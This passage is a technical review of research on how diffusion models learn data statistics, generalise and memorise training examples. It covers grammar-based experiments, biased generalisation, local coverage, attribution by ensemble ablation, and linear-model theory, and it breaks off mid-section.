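Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, used a different test to find which statistics a network relies on. They trained a U-Net on greyscale CIFAR-10 images and measured how well it predicted the noise in held-back images and in two sets of "clones", which are random images drawn from Gaussian distributions. One set has the same mean as CIFAR-10 but no correlations between pixels, and the other has the same mean and covariance.

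A linear denoiser has the same average error on real pictures as on clones with the same mean and covariance. If a network does better on the real pictures, it must be using higher-order correlations that the clones lack, such as those that sharp edges produce. These correlations involve three or more pixel values at once, and the covariance does not determine them.

At first, the network's error was the same on all three sets. Then the error on the clones without correlations stopped improving, while the errors on the covariance clones and the real pictures continued to fall together. After about 1,000 training steps, the network began to do better on the real pictures than on the covariance clones. By then it had processed about 100,000 noisy images, or roughly two passes through the dataset, which is long before copying would be expected. The same sequence appeared when the researchers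 tested the network at a single noise level, and with portraits of celebrities.

The experiment separates pairwise correlations from everything beyond them. It does not show in which order the network learns the higher ones.

### How many examples each statistic takes

To explain the delay, Bardone and colleagues analysed artificial data in d dimensions that are standard Gaussian noise except along two directions, a and b. Along a, the data are Gaussian with a larger variance, so this direction shows up in the covariance. Along b, the data include a random choice between two equally likely values, scaled so that the variance is 1, the same as for the noise.

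The covariance cannot reveal b. A fair coin that lands on −1 or +1 has mean 0 and variance 1, just like the standard bell curve, and the average of x³ is 0 for both. They first differ in the average of x⁴, which is 1 for the coin and 3 for the bell curve. The corresponding statistic is the fourth cumulant, which for a variable with mean zero is

E[x⁴] − 3 (E[x²])²

It equals −2 for the coin and 0 for any Gaussian.

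The denoiser in this analysis has one hidden neuron, whose weights form a vector w of length 1, and it never trains on the same example twice. Let α be the overlap between w and the direction it has to find, which is 1 when they coincide. A random starting direction in d dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given one, so α starts at about 1/√d. While it is small, each training step with learning rate η changes it on average by

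Δα ≈ η c α^(k* − 1)

Here c is a constant and k* is the diffusion information exponent, the lowest order at which the data differ from standard Gaussian noise in a way that this neuron, trained with this loss, can use. The exponent is 2 for direction a and 4 for direction b. With k* = 4, a small overlap grows extremely slowly because the growth is proportional to the cube of the overlap.

We can work out from this rule how many examples the neuron needs. With k* = 4 and a starting overlap of 1/√d, leaving the slow phase takes about d/η steps. The learning rate must stay below about 1/√(nd), or the randomness of individual examples overwhelms the signal. Each step uses a new example, so n ≈ d/η ≈ d√(nd), which gives n ≈ d³. In general, the neuron needs about d^(k* − 1) examples, apart from logarithmic factors. That is about d examples for the covariance and d³ for the fourth cumulant. Bardone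 and colleagues prove that this many examples are enough and that substantially fewer are not.

The theory predicts the right order of learning but greatly overestimates how many examples are needed for real images. A greyscale CIFAR-10 image has d = 1,024 pixels, so d³ is about 1.1 billion examples. With batches of 100, the U-Net would need roughly 11 million steps to learn more than pairwise correlations, but it took about 1,000. The comparison is rough because the constants are unknown. Bardone and colleagues also note that better algorithms might need only d² examples, about a million here, but that even this would not fully explain the U-Net's speed.

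They suspect that the artificial data isolate the higher-order statistics too completely. If the coin flip along b is positively correlated with the variation along a, learning a helps the neuron find b, and about d examples (again ignoring logarithmic factors) can be enough to learn both. This requires the neuron's starting direction to have overlaps of the same sign with a and b. Real photographs probably contain many such correlations. But then the theory no longer predicts a wide gap between the two stages, so it can explain either the delay or the speed but not yet both.

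### Learning a grammar from the bottom up

Researchers can use an artificial grammar to check which rules a network has learned. One such grammar, the random hierarchy model, starts from one hidden symbol and replaces it with a string of s symbols. It then replaces each of those with another s symbols, and after L rounds in total the string has d = s^L visible symbols. Each level has its own vocabulary of v symbols. Every hidden symbol has m equally likely replacements, called synonyms, which are drawn at random when the grammar is created. No two symbols share a replacement, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from a visible string to the hidden symbols.

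In *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) trained overparameterised diffusion models on such strings, using noise that changed symbols at random. They stopped training when the loss on held-out strings levelled off or began to rise. Models trained on few strings generated strings that followed only the lowest rules, which govern short runs of neighbouring symbols. With more training strings, the generated strings also followed the higher rules, which connect distant parts of a string. When the researchers supplied new strings at every step, the models learned the rules in the same order during training.

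The proposed mechanism relies on the fact that synonyms occur in the same contexts. A learner that groups short strings with similar contexts can treat each group as a single hidden symbol. It can then look for patterns among the hidden symbols, group those, and move up another level. (The language tool word2vec does something similar when it gives words that occur in similar contexts similar representations.)

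To form the groups, the learner has to detect correlations between a visible symbol and more distant groups of symbols. Each additional level weakens these correlations, because it adds another random choice among m synonyms. For rules at level ℓ, the typical correlation and the random error in measuring it from n strings are approximately

correlation: 1/√(v³ m^(ℓ+2))

random error: 1/√(v² m n)

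The correlation stands out once n exceeds v·m^(ℓ+1). Learning the whole grammar therefore takes about v·m^(L+1) strings, which grows as a power of the string length d and not exponentially. (The lowest rules take only about v·m strings, since the learner just has to see each short string that the grammar allows.)

Favero and colleagues tested the assumption that a network learns a rule when the correlation becomes detectable. For grammars with two levels, they measured how many training strings a network needed before half of its output obeyed the top-level rules. As they increased m, this number grew roughly as m³, as predicted. The number of strings needed by a simple clustering program that used only the correlations grew in the same way. They used U-Nets whose filters had the same branching structure as the grammar, but they expect the result to hold for other sufficiently expressive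 networks.

They found a similar progression in models trained on real data. The text model MD4 made a single pass through about ten billion tokens (words or parts of words). After one billion, it produced plausible short phrases but no coherent sentences. With further training, its words became correlated over longer distances. For an image model trained on ImageNet, the researchers compared generated and real pictures at successive layers of an image classifier. The pictures matched first in the early layers, which respond to local features, and later in the deeper layers. Object-like shapes had appeared by step 10,000, before the model had trained on any picture twice.

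Low-order statistics are distinct from local patterns and can span a whole image. The covariance of photographs, for example, includes correlations between distant pixels, because large areas such as skies tend to have one colour. A network can therefore learn the broad layout of colours early, while the objects in its pictures still make no sense.

### Valid strings that are only copies

The grammar also lets researchers tell valid new output from copied output. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero and colleagues trained networks until they copied their training data. For a grammar with v = 16, m = 4 and three levels, the formula gives 4,096 strings. A network trained on 256 strings produced valid output only once it had begun to copy. With 16,384 strings, more than 85 per cent of the output was valid after about 4,096 steps, well before copying began.

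In a deeper grammar, with v = 16, m = 3, s = 2 and five levels, a network trained on 1,024 of the roughly 10¹⁶ possible strings could learn some rules but not others.

| Level of rule | Symbols it spans | Strings needed | Result with 1,024 strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | about 50 | learned before copying |
| 2 | 4 | about 430 | learned before copying |
| 3 | 8 | about 1,300 | near the limit |
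| 4 | 16 | about 3,900 | valid only through copying |
| 5 | 32 | about 11,700 | valid only through copying |

This network eventually obeyed the grammar's deepest rules, but only because it was copying training strings that already obeyed them. A researcher who measured only the share of valid strings would therefore wrongly conclude that it had learned the whole grammar. Before it began copying, it had generalised only partially, as Favero and colleagues also saw in faces. Two networks trained on separate sets of 1,024 strings gave nearly the same outputs until copying began, though this agreement does not rule out a subtler bias towards the training set.

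More examples help in the grammar because each one is a new random combination. Photographs of similar scenes may add less. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) tested this with pictures combining four shapes with eight colours. Adding more of the 32 combinations to the training data helped the models generate unseen combinations more than adding pictures of combinations already in the data did.

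### Does this order cause generalisation?

These experiments show that networks learn useful statistics and rules in order, with the mean before the covariance, pairwise correlations before higher-order ones, and short-range rules before long-range ones. To avoid copying, a network only needs to learn all of these before it learns the individual training examples. It would generalise just as well if it learned every rule of a grammar at once, as long as it did so before it began copying. The order in which it learns them matters if learning the early ones makes it possible to learn the later ones, as in the clustering account, where a learner needs the lower-level groups to find the higher-level ones.

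The grammar experiments come closest to connecting the order of learning with generalisation. Given enough training strings, when a network learns a rule depends on the grammar, while the time before it starts to copy grows in proportion to n. More data therefore makes deeper rules detectable and leaves more time to learn them. But the clustering program, which uses no neural network, needs similar amounts of data. At least part of the order comes from the data, since any learner will be late to find a pattern that takes 10,000 examples to distinguish from chance. The networks may not need a special preference for simple functions to learn in this order.

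The Gaussian stage cannot explain the quality of the final images. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) analyses linear models but acknowledges that real data are not Gaussian and that good generative models capture higher-order correlations.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues' poor results with rearranged faces are further evidence against a purely Gaussian explanation. Rearranging the pixels of every face in the same way only reorders the entries of the covariance matrix, so the best linear denoiser works exactly as well as before. A network that generalised only by learning the mean and covariance should have been unaffected too, unless its architecture made the rearranged covariance harder to learn. The spatial arrangement of the pixels must also matter.

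None of these studies of diffusion models directly tested whether the bias towards low-order statistics affects how well they generalise. Such a test would change the network's bias and keep the data and the rest of the training the same, as Mingard and colleagues did with classifiers by changing the size of the starting weights. Kadkhodaie and colleagues instead changed the data, training denoisers on artificial images for which the patterns their networks favour are not the best ones. The networks still used those patterns and removed noise less well than the best possible denoiser. This is evidence that a network's bias affects how well it generalises, but this bias is towards patterns that follow the shapes in an image, not towards the mean and covariance.

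## How training examples influence outputs before copying begins

A model can avoid copying and still depend heavily on its training set. For example, a portrait generator trained on 1,000 people might give new faces features that are more common among those people than elsewhere. Counting copies would not reveal this, so researchers have used other tests, such as changing the training set and checking whether the output changes.

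### Networks drift apart while the loss is still falling

Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, trained 15 networks on separate sets of 1,024 greyscale celebrity portraits. At many points during training, they generated 512 faces from each network, using the same noise for all of them. They then compared the faces from all 105 pairs of networks by cosine distance, which for two images a and b is

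1 − a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The average distance fell until about epoch 620 and then rose, while the loss on held-back portraits kept falling until about epoch 1,333. At epoch 620, the two faces in nearly every pair looked the same. By epoch 1,333, some pairs differed visibly, and some faces had taken on features of the nearest portrait in their own network's training set. Yet fewer than one face in a thousand counted as a copy under the one-third rule at any checkpoint.

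The researchers call the interval between the two minima biased generalisation, meaning that generated samples are closer to the training data than fair new samples would be. Randomness in training could make two networks drift apart even without this bias, so the researchers gave both networks in a pair the same noisy portraits and compared the noise that each predicted. Before the turning point, the predictions differed equally on new portraits and on portraits from one network's training set. Afterwards the two differences diverged, so the networks were treating training images differently from new ones.

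Disagreement in the two-network test can reach its minimum before the loss on new data does, because it measures only one part of a denoiser's excess error on new data. That part is the variance, and the other is the error shared by all training sets. What Garnier-Brun and colleagues call bias is therefore closer to what statisticians call variance. When the loss on new data is at its lowest, the two parts are changing at equal and opposite rates, so if the shared error is still falling, the variance must already be rising. This reasoning applies to squared differences between denoisers, not cosine distances between finished images, so it doesn't predict the exact epochs of the minima. But it suggests that a phase in which disagreement rises while the loss still falls is normal for any learner that keeps improving by using details of its own sample.

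### A grammar with a known right answer

Garnier-Brun and colleagues repeated the study with an artificial grammar much like the random hierarchy model. Its strings have 16 symbols and four levels of rules, and some replacements are more common than others. An exact algorithm called belief propagation computes the right denoiser from the rules. They could also make the algorithm ignore the highest levels of the grammar, which gives the best denoiser for a model that has learned only the lower levels.

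This grammar let them measure closeness to the training set directly. For each generated string, they found the training string with the most matching symbols. They did the same for fresh strings from the grammar, then computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of match counts. The divergence would be zero if generated strings were as close to the training set as fresh ones. For networks trained on 12,000 strings, it reached its minimum well before the loss on held-back strings did.

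In another test, they added noise to a string, had the network remove it, and counted how many symbols came back unchanged. When the divergence was at its minimum, the network restored training strings and new strings equally well, relative to the right denoiser. When the held-back loss was at its minimum, it restored training strings better than new ones, but it had also improved on new strings, so it was learning more about both the grammar and its own examples.

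How much of the grammar a network learned before the drift began depended on the number of training strings.

| Training strings | Levels learned before the drift | Biased phase |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | lowest two of four | wide |
| 12,000 | lowest three | narrower |
| 70,000 | nearly all four | negligible |

According to the researchers, 12,000 strings determine the lower rules so well that a network learns the same ones from any two samples of that size, but they only partly determine the top level. A network that keeps training approximates the top level from the examples it happens to have. This approximation is better than having none, so the held-back loss falls, but a network trained on other examples arrives at a different approximation.

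The loss itself splits into two parts that show why held-back data can miss the change. These networks output a probability for each symbol. If D* is the right set of probabilities, D the network's, and x₀ the clean string written as zeros and ones, the loss is

−D*·log D − (x₀ − D*)·log D

On new data, the clean strings that could have produced a given noisy input average to D*, so the second term averages to zero. On training data, a network can lower the second term by becoming overconfident about the strings it trained on. In the biased phase, the second term began to fall markedly on training strings while the first term was still falling on new strings.

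### The same effect without a network

Garnier-Brun and colleagues also produced biased generalisation without a neural network or any training. Their sampler picks a random training string and keeps each of its symbols with probability

1 / (1 + 5e^(−ε))

When the sampler does not keep a symbol, it substitutes one of the other five in the alphabet. At ε = 0 the output is completely random, at ε = 3 the sampler keeps about 80 per cent of the symbols, and at very large ε it copies. As ε increased, the loss on held-back data fell and then rose. At its lowest point, the strings were already much closer to the training set than fair samples would be. Biroli and Mézard found a related result for kernel density estimation, which estimates a distribution by placing a small bump of probability on each example. In high dimensions, the estimate already depends strongly on the individual examples at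 the bump width that best matches the true distribution.

Even this crude sampler shows a pull towards the training set, so a preference for simple functions is not needed to produce it. But the sampler does not model the grammar, and many of the strings it alters will break the rules. The trained networks learned the lower rules before their outputs began to depend on their own training examples. A network's bias towards simple functions may help to explain how much it learns before that point.

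The portrait networks were small, and the researchers did not test large models. They also offer no remedy for the dependence on the training set. Stopping training at the point of closest agreement would reduce it, but the network would then denoise new images less well than if training had continued.

### Where training images have an advantage

Kaiser and Kollmann use the term structural memorisation for any systematic difference in how a model treats training data and unseen data, whether or not it generates copies. They measure it at each noise level with the relative generalisation gap:

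G(σ) = (error on held-back images − error on training images) / error on training images

A gap of 0.5 means that the squared error is 50 per cent higher on held-back images than on training images. In EDM and EDM2, the gap peaked at intermediate noise and dropped sharply on either side. A denoiser returns roughly the average image when the noise is very high and hardly changes its input when the noise is very low. Having trained on an image therefore helps most in between, where the noisy picture contains enough information to identify the image but not enough to show its details.

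To model an imperfect network, they use the exact denoiser for a training set blurred by Gaussian noise of size δ. If D̂ is the perfect-fit denoiser, the imperfect one is

D_δ(x, σ) = [δ²x + σ² D̂(x, √(σ² + δ²))] / (σ² + δ²)

In the earlier example, with training points at −1 and +1, a noise level of 0.3 and a noisy value of 0.2, the perfect-fit denoiser returned 0.98, while the right answer for uniform data was 0.20. This formula gives 0.50 with δ = 0.3 and 0.24 with δ = 0.6. Kaiser and Kollmann placed training points and held-back points alternately around a circle and found that the gap peaked at intermediate noise, as in real models. The gap widened as δ shrank and narrowed as they added points.

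The toy model explains the shape of the gap better than it explains generalisation, because a sampler that follows D_δ to zero noise produces only grainy copies of the training examples.

### What happens to the gap during sampling

The sampler starts from pure noise, so its intermediate images have no clean originals and G is undefined for them. Kaiser and Kollmann took the intermediate images from EDM2 models trained on ImageNet and had the models predict the finished image from each. They compared the prediction with its 20 most similar training images and its 20 most similar held-out images of the same class, using features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image network.

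The predictions were closer to the training images than to the held-back ones, especially at low noise. They were also less similar to both sets than predictions made from noisy real photographs were. The sampler therefore passes through images unlike those the network was trained on, and a denoising test on noisy photographs does not fully describe what the network does during generation.

With longer training and in larger models, the predictions became more similar to both the training images and the held-back images, but similarity to the training images rose faster. This trend is better evidence than the size of the difference at any one moment, because the two reference sets stayed the same throughout. Similarity to the held-back images did not fall in any of the settings tested, even though the denoising error on such images eventually rose. Overfitting the training objective therefore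 does not necessarily make the pictures look less realistic. However, a model whose output became less varied could also score well, because the measure considers only the nearest real images.

Further experiments suggest that the networks may memorise long-range structure more than local detail. Kaiser and Kollmann sorted CIFAR-10 into different numbers of classes with a clustering program and gave EDM the class as an extra input. More classes, and so fewer images in each, produced a larger gap, mainly at the higher noise levels. They also had EDM2 denoise small patches of a picture separately and joined the results, which greatly reduced the gap. Part of this reduction may be arithmetic, since patches give the network less information and a larger training error makes G smaller. Still, the result fits the grammar experiment, where networks learned the same short-range rules but relied on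 their own examples for the long-range ones.

### Which examples a model copies

A single model can copy some training images while producing new pictures elsewhere. Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, attribute this to local coverage, the density of training data around a point. Let p(x) be the probability that a random example from the true distribution falls within a fixed distance of x. Among n training examples, about n·p(x) will do so, and the chance that none does is

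(1 − p(x))ⁿ ≈ e^(−n·p(x))

If each training example has a 1 in 10,000 chance, p(x), of falling near a point x, there is a 90 per cent chance that none of 1,000 examples does. With 20,000 examples, that chance is 14 per cent. Merger and Goldt treat the diffusion model as a kernel density estimator, which places a bump of probability on each training example. The model can generate something between the examples where many bumps overlap and the estimate is smooth, but can only return the training example where a bump stands alone. They prove that the change is abrupt in the limit of high dimension d, with the number of examples n growing exponentially in d. The estimate is smooth if n·p(x) grows exponentially with d and breaks into isolated peaks if n·p(x) shrinks exponentially.

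They tested the idea by training U-Nets for a million steps on subsets of CIFAR-10 and of the celebrity portraits, then generating 4,000 images from each. They measured isolation as the average squared distance from a training image to its ten nearest neighbours. The models copied isolated images more often. With more training data, copying declined and depended less on isolation. The models copied trucks and cars, which vary more in their pixels, more often than aeroplanes and ships, many of which share a blue background. They also copied portraits with hats, about 5 per cent of the collection, more often than those without.

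Copying rose gradually as training images became more isolated, rather than abruptly as the theory predicts. The researchers suspect the finite dimension of real images is responsible. The theory also does not predict the width of the bumps. A perfect fit at zero noise has bumps of zero width and produces only copies, so something outside the theory, such as early stopping or the network's smoothness, must keep the bumps wide.

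The copying measure is also somewhat biased towards the hypothesis. The one-third rule depends on how far away the second-nearest training image is. An isolated photograph has no close neighbours, so even a distorted version of it counts as a copy. An equally distorted version of an aeroplane against a blue sky may not count, because other training images of blue skies are close to it. Merger and Goldt put held-back images through the same calculation and found that the result had almost no relation to isolation. This rules out a purely geometric artefact, but the models could still be distorting both kinds of image equally.

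Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that diffusion models copy typical examples first. Both findings can hold if "typical" and "isolated" measure different things. A photograph of an ordinary truck consists of common parts but may have no near neighbour when images are compared pixel by pixel. The studies also differ in method, since one concerns the order in which copying begins and the other compares copying rates after a fixed amount of training. Merger and Goldt acknowledge that pixel distance may be the wrong measure if networks compare images in some learned representation. Applying both measures to the same models throughout training could resolve the apparent disagreement.

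### Removing one example at a time

The most direct test of an example's influence is to train again without it and see whether the output changes. Doing this for every example would take as many training runs as there are examples. *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (Dai and Gifford, 2026, *Nature Communications*) avoids these repeated runs by using an ensemble of networks, each trained on a different part of the data. At each step of generation, the ensemble averages its members' predictions.

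Each training example has its own binary code, with one digit per network, and a network trains on the example only if its digit is 1. All codes contain the same number of ones. With four networks, example A might have the code 1100 and example B the code 1010. Switching off networks 1 and 2 removes every trace of A, while B still influences the output through network 3. This works for any pair of examples, because two different codes with the same number of ones each have a 1 where the other has a 0. In an earlier preprint, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, Dai and Gifford (2024) used 22 networks for most ensembles. That allows up to 705,432 different codes, enough for every image in the largest collection they studied.

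One way to test an image is to generate it again from the same noise with each training example removed in turn. The largest change that any removal causes is the image's counterfactual radius. Across 24 ensembles trained on between 256 and 162,770 images, the average radius fell roughly as an inverse power of the training set's size, a pattern called attribution decay. The power law accounted for 85 per cent of the variation (on logarithmic scales) when changes were measured in pixels, and 59 per cent when they were measured with OpenCLIP, a network that compares what images depict. The radius also fell as the training set grew when each removal took out all the pictures of one person or all the works of one artist.

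One ensemble, trained on 50,000 artworks, generated a picture whose nearest training image was an eighteenth-century landscape by Thomas Jones. When the researchers removed all of Jones's work, the ensemble produced almost the same picture. Judging by similarity had therefore identified the wrong source, and this error was more common with larger training sets. Of 3,731 generated handwritten digits in pure black and white, 14 stayed identical whichever training example was removed.

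Dai and Gifford checked several other explanations. They trained 1,282 ordinary models from scratch on sets of 256 and 1,024 digits, leaving out one image each time, and the radius was again smaller for the larger set. It was also smaller for larger sets when they removed a fixed share of the data instead of a single image, and when images in small and large sets received the same number of passes.

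### One example and the whole set

Attribution decay seems to conflict with biased generalisation, but one study removes a single training example and the other replaces all of them. Suppose a model's only output is the average of n independent numbers, each with variance 1. For large n, removing one number typically changes the output by about 1/n, while replacing all of them with new independent numbers typically changes it by about √(2/n), which is much larger.

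| Change to the training set | Size of the effect | n = 1,024 | n = 162,770 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace every example | √(2/n) | 0.044 | 0.0035 |
| Retrain without one example | 1/n | 0.001 | 0.000006 |
| Switch off half of a 22-network ensemble | about 0.22/√n | 0.007 | 0.0005 |

With 1,024 training examples, replacing all of them changes the output about 45 times as much as removing one. An output can therefore clearly depend on the training set as a whole even when no single example makes a noticeable difference. The relevant n is local coverage, the number of training examples near the output. If only three training images resemble the image a model is generating, removing one of them may change the output a great deal, however large the training set is.

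The last row of the table assumes that each example goes to half of the networks. Switching off those networks also changes the weight of every other example, and in this simple case that side effect is much larger than the effect of the missing example. The ensemble therefore overstates how much one example matters, which strengthens the conclusion that most examples matter little. But the measured decline probably also reflects the two-network test's finding that networks trained on different subsets agree more closely as the subsets grow. Averaging also dilutes any image that one network has memorised with the outputs of networks that never trained on it, so an ensemble may copy less than an ordinary model.

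Dai and Gifford conclude that attribution to a single image, person or artist is "practically impossible on contemporary generative diffusion models". This is an extrapolation, because some commercial models train on about a billion images, roughly 6,000 times as many as in their largest experiment. Their conclusion concerns typical outputs, and they note that large models still produce a near-exact copy about once in a million images. It also does not cover groups of examples, since removing thousands of related pictures together could still change an output.

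Even a copied picture can be unattributable. If a photograph occurs a hundred times in the training data, removing one instance leaves 99 others, and the model may still reproduce it. By this test, the output would not be attributable to any one of the hundred files, although it came from them. Dai and Gifford suspect that this kind of redundancy, spread across many images that share features, causes attribution decay in general. They expect that removing duplicates, which reduces copying, could also make the remaining influence easier to trace.

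## What linear models explain

A network that computes only linear functions is too simple to generate a convincing photograph, but its training can be solved exactly. The network learns some parts of the data before others, there is a best time to stop training it, and two such networks trained on separate data come to produce similar outputs. The solution therefore shows how much of the behaviour of image networks could come from the mean and covariance of the data alone.

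### One direction at a time

Suppose the data have mean zero, and rotate the axes to the principal directions of the training set, along which the components are uncorrelated. At a single noise level, training then splits into d separate problems. Let v be the variance of the training examples along one direction, and let the network's score there be ax, so that the slope a is the only thing to learn. The noisy value is x = αx₀ + σε, with variance α²v + σ². The denoising loss, multiplied by σ² as a weighting, is

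E(σax + ε)² = σ²(α²v + σ²)a² + 2σ²a + 1

Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with extremely small steps, changes a at a rate of minus the derivative:

da/dτ = −2σ² − 2σ²(α²v + σ²)a

Starting from a = 0, the solution is

a(τ) = −(1 − exp(−2σ²(α²v + σ²)τ)) / (α²v + σ²)

Farghly and colleagues derive the same result in matrix form. The first term in the equation for da/dτ lowers the slope in every direction at the same rate, whether or not the training examples vary in that direction. The second term slows this decrease, more strongly in directions where the variance is larger.

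In the earlier example, σ² is 0.01, α² is 0.99, and the true variance is 1 in both directions, so the correct slope is −1 in both. The slopes with v = 1 and v = 0 both start falling at 0.02 per unit of time. The slope with v = 1 levels off at −1, while the slope with v = 0 passes −1 near τ = 50 and continues towards −100. The squared errors on new data are as follows:

| Training time τ | Error where v = 1 | Error where v = 0 | Sum |
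|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.14 | under 0.001 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 500 | 0 | 73 | 73 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 3,870 | 3,870 |

The sum is lowest at about τ = 56. Each slope settles over a time of 1/(2σ²(α²v + σ²)), so a slope settles sooner when the training-set variance v is larger. This is simple-first learning if "simple" means high-variance. The difference in timing also creates the useful stopping time.

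This example is easier than real data, where no single stopping time suits every direction. While a slope is still falling freely, it equals −2σ²τ, which would be correct if the noisy data had variance 1/(2σ²τ) in that direction. Stopping at τ = 50 therefore amounts to assuming a variance of 1 wherever the training set gives no information, which is correct in this example. If the true variance in the missing direction were 0.01, the correct slope would be about −50, and the network would not reach it until about τ = 3,500.

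The result also depends on where training starts. A score of zero corresponds to a denoiser that returns its input (rescaled if α is below 1). If the network instead outputs the denoised value, and that output starts at zero, its score starts with a slope of −1/σ² = −100. This is already the overfitted slope in the missing direction, so early stopping cannot help there.

The choice of output also changes which functions count as smooth. The high-variance directions settle first, and the final slope in those directions is gentlest for the score but steepest for the denoiser. "Networks learn smooth functions first" is therefore true of this network when it is described by its score and false when it is described by its denoiser, although its samples could be the same.

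### What a finite training set leaves out

Sampling error makes v differ from the true variance λ in every direction. Merger and Goldt (2025), in *Generalization Dynamics of Linear Diffusion Models*, calculate the cost at the end of training. Apart from errors in the mean, the squared error in predicting the noise is larger on new data than on training data by

σ²α²(λ − v) / (α²v + σ² + γ)²

for each principal direction of the training set. Here γ is the strength of a penalty on the squared weights. With λ = 1, v = 0, no penalty and the noise level used above, the gap is 99, although the noise itself has variance 1. A penalty of 0.1 cuts the gap to 0.8. It also shifts the correct slope in the other direction from −1 to −0.91, because the penalty acts like extra variance everywhere. The best strength is therefore smaller for larger training sets, which have less missing variance to make up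 for.

Adding noise to the training examples also regularises the model. For a linear score and Gaussian data, *Diffusion Removes Langevin's Conditioning Dependence* (2026) finds that training on noisy examples recovers the sample covariance plus the noise variance σ² in every direction. Training on clean examples and stopping early regularises only the directions the data leave undetermined, but the paper identifies a regime in which the two methods are practically equivalent.

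When n is smaller than d, most of the overfitting comes from the directions with v = 0. Photographs lead to less overfitting than the example suggests because their variance is concentrated in a few directions. If a direction with v = 0 has a true variance of 0.01 instead of 1, the gap falls from 99 to 0.99. Merger and Goldt describe the concentration of variance with a power law, in which the variance of the direction ranked r is proportional to r^(−k). A steeper power law also slows learning and makes the best stopping time later.

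Once n exceeds d, the shape of the covariance stops mattering. For Gaussian data and a very weak penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the generated and true distributions is roughly

d / (4n) per dimension

The divergence does not change if we stretch both distributions in the same way, and a suitable stretch turns any covariance without zero variances into the identity. With the dimensions of CIFAR-10 and 50,000 examples, the divergence is 0.015 per pixel value, or about 47 in total, and doubling the data halves it.

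More data also delays the best stopping time in the linear model, as in image networks. But in directions without training variance, the overfitted slope takes a time of 1/(2σ⁴) to develop, which does not depend on n. In the two-direction example, increasing the number of well-sampled directions for every missing one from one to ten moves the best stopping time only from about 56 to about 75. This dependence is much weaker than the proportionality to n that Bonnaire, Favero and their colleagues measured in real networks.

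Merger and Goldt also point out that the choice of loss affects how serious overfitting looks. Predicting the clean data instead of the noise gives the same linear model if the starting points match, but it divides the squared error by α²/σ², which is 99 at the noise level above. Low-variance directions matter mainly at low noise, so the test loss on clean data can look low even when the model is badly wrong in those directions.

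### The order of learning in real networks

Wang and Pehlevan (2025), in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias*, solve the sampler's equation as well as the training equation, so they can follow the generated distribution during training. It is Gaussian throughout. The generated variance in each direction moves along an S-shaped curve from a common starting value to the variance in the data. They define the emergence time as the moment when it reaches the geometric mean of its starting and final values, and find

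emergence time ∝ 1/v

so a direction with a tenth of the variance takes about ten times as long. They call this spectral bias, after the spectrum of variances in the data. In photographs the high-variance directions are mostly coarse patterns, such as the outline of a face, so a model that stops early would get the fine detail wrong.

The law also holds for a symmetric two-layer linear network and for a linear convolution whose filter is as wide as the image. In the convolution, the directions are waves of different frequencies, and training speeds up in proportion to the number of pixels. In simulations with small filters, the dependence on variance was weaker and sometimes reversed.

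Wang and Pehlevan then trained nonlinear networks and fitted an emergence time proportional to v^(−a). They left out directions whose starting variance was within a factor of two of the target, since their emergence times are unreliable.

| Network and data | Exponent a | Delay for a tenth of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear theory | about 1 | 10 times |
| Fully connected, Gaussian data in 512 dimensions | 1.05 to 1.13 | 11 to 13 times |
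| Fully connected, faces, rising variances | 0.48 | 3 times |
| Fully connected, faces, falling variances | 0.35 | 2.2 times |
| Convolutional U-Net, faces | about 0 | none |

The match on Gaussian data is impressive because the fully connected network is deep and nonlinear and uses the same weights at all noise levels. On faces, this network still learns directions in order of variance, but with shorter delays. The U-Net loses this order. Its early samples were patches of locally consistent colour without the outline of a face, and all the variances that increased did so together. Width seems to be responsible, since convolutional networks with 4 channels learned more slowly and in order of variance, while those with 128 channels learned nearly all directions at once.

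This can be consistent with the results of Bardone and colleagues, whose U-Net relied on the mean and covariance for its first 1,000 steps. They compared the covariance as a whole with higher-order statistics, and a U-Net could learn all parts of the covariance at about the same time and still learn them before those statistics. In that case, the linear theory is wrong about the order in which the parts of the covariance are learned. It also cannot describe the later stage, when the network learns higher-order statistics.

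### Why two models agree

Linear models trained on two large samples from the same source agree closely because the samples have nearly the same mean and covariance. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, asked how much of the agreement between real networks has the same cause. They trained a convolutional network and a transformer on each of two separate sets of 30,000 faces. All four networks produced similar faces from the same noise, and these resembled the linear model's output. When the researchers split the data so that the two halves had different means or variances, the networks agreed much less. This is direct evidence that sharing a mean and covariance contributes to the agreement.

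They also calculated the effect of a small sample. Averaged over training sets, the linear denoiser behaves like the right denoiser at a higher noise variance κ, which satisfies

κ = σ² + (κ/n) Σₖ λₖ/(λₖ + κ)

where λₖ is the true variance in direction k. If all the variances are 1 and σ² is 0.01, then κ is 0.020 for n = 2d and 0.105 for n = d. A model with as many examples as dimensions thus removes detail as if the noise variance were ten times larger. The effect is strongest in low-variance directions and pulls samples towards the average image.

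Real networks showed this too. U-Nets trained on 3,000 faces produced smooth faces close to the average one, with too little variance in the middle and lower directions. With about 30,000 training faces, this shortfall disappeared. The theory also predicts which starting noises will cause the largest disagreements between two networks. For U-Nets trained on 30,000 faces, the rank correlation between predicted and measured disagreement was 0.33 over 1,000 starting noises, which is weak but clearly above chance. The disagreements were much larger than predicted, so most of the difference between two trained networks is nonlinear.

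### Agreement without finding the main pattern

*Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* uses a linear generator to study what can be inferred about the true distribution when two models agree. The data are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction except one, called u, where the variance is 1 + β. This direction represents a hidden factor that affects many variables together, such as the lighting of a scene. The generator multiplies random noise z by the square root of the sample covariance, plus a small penalty term that the formulas below leave out.

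Three numbers between 0 and 1, called order parameters, summarise the outcome:

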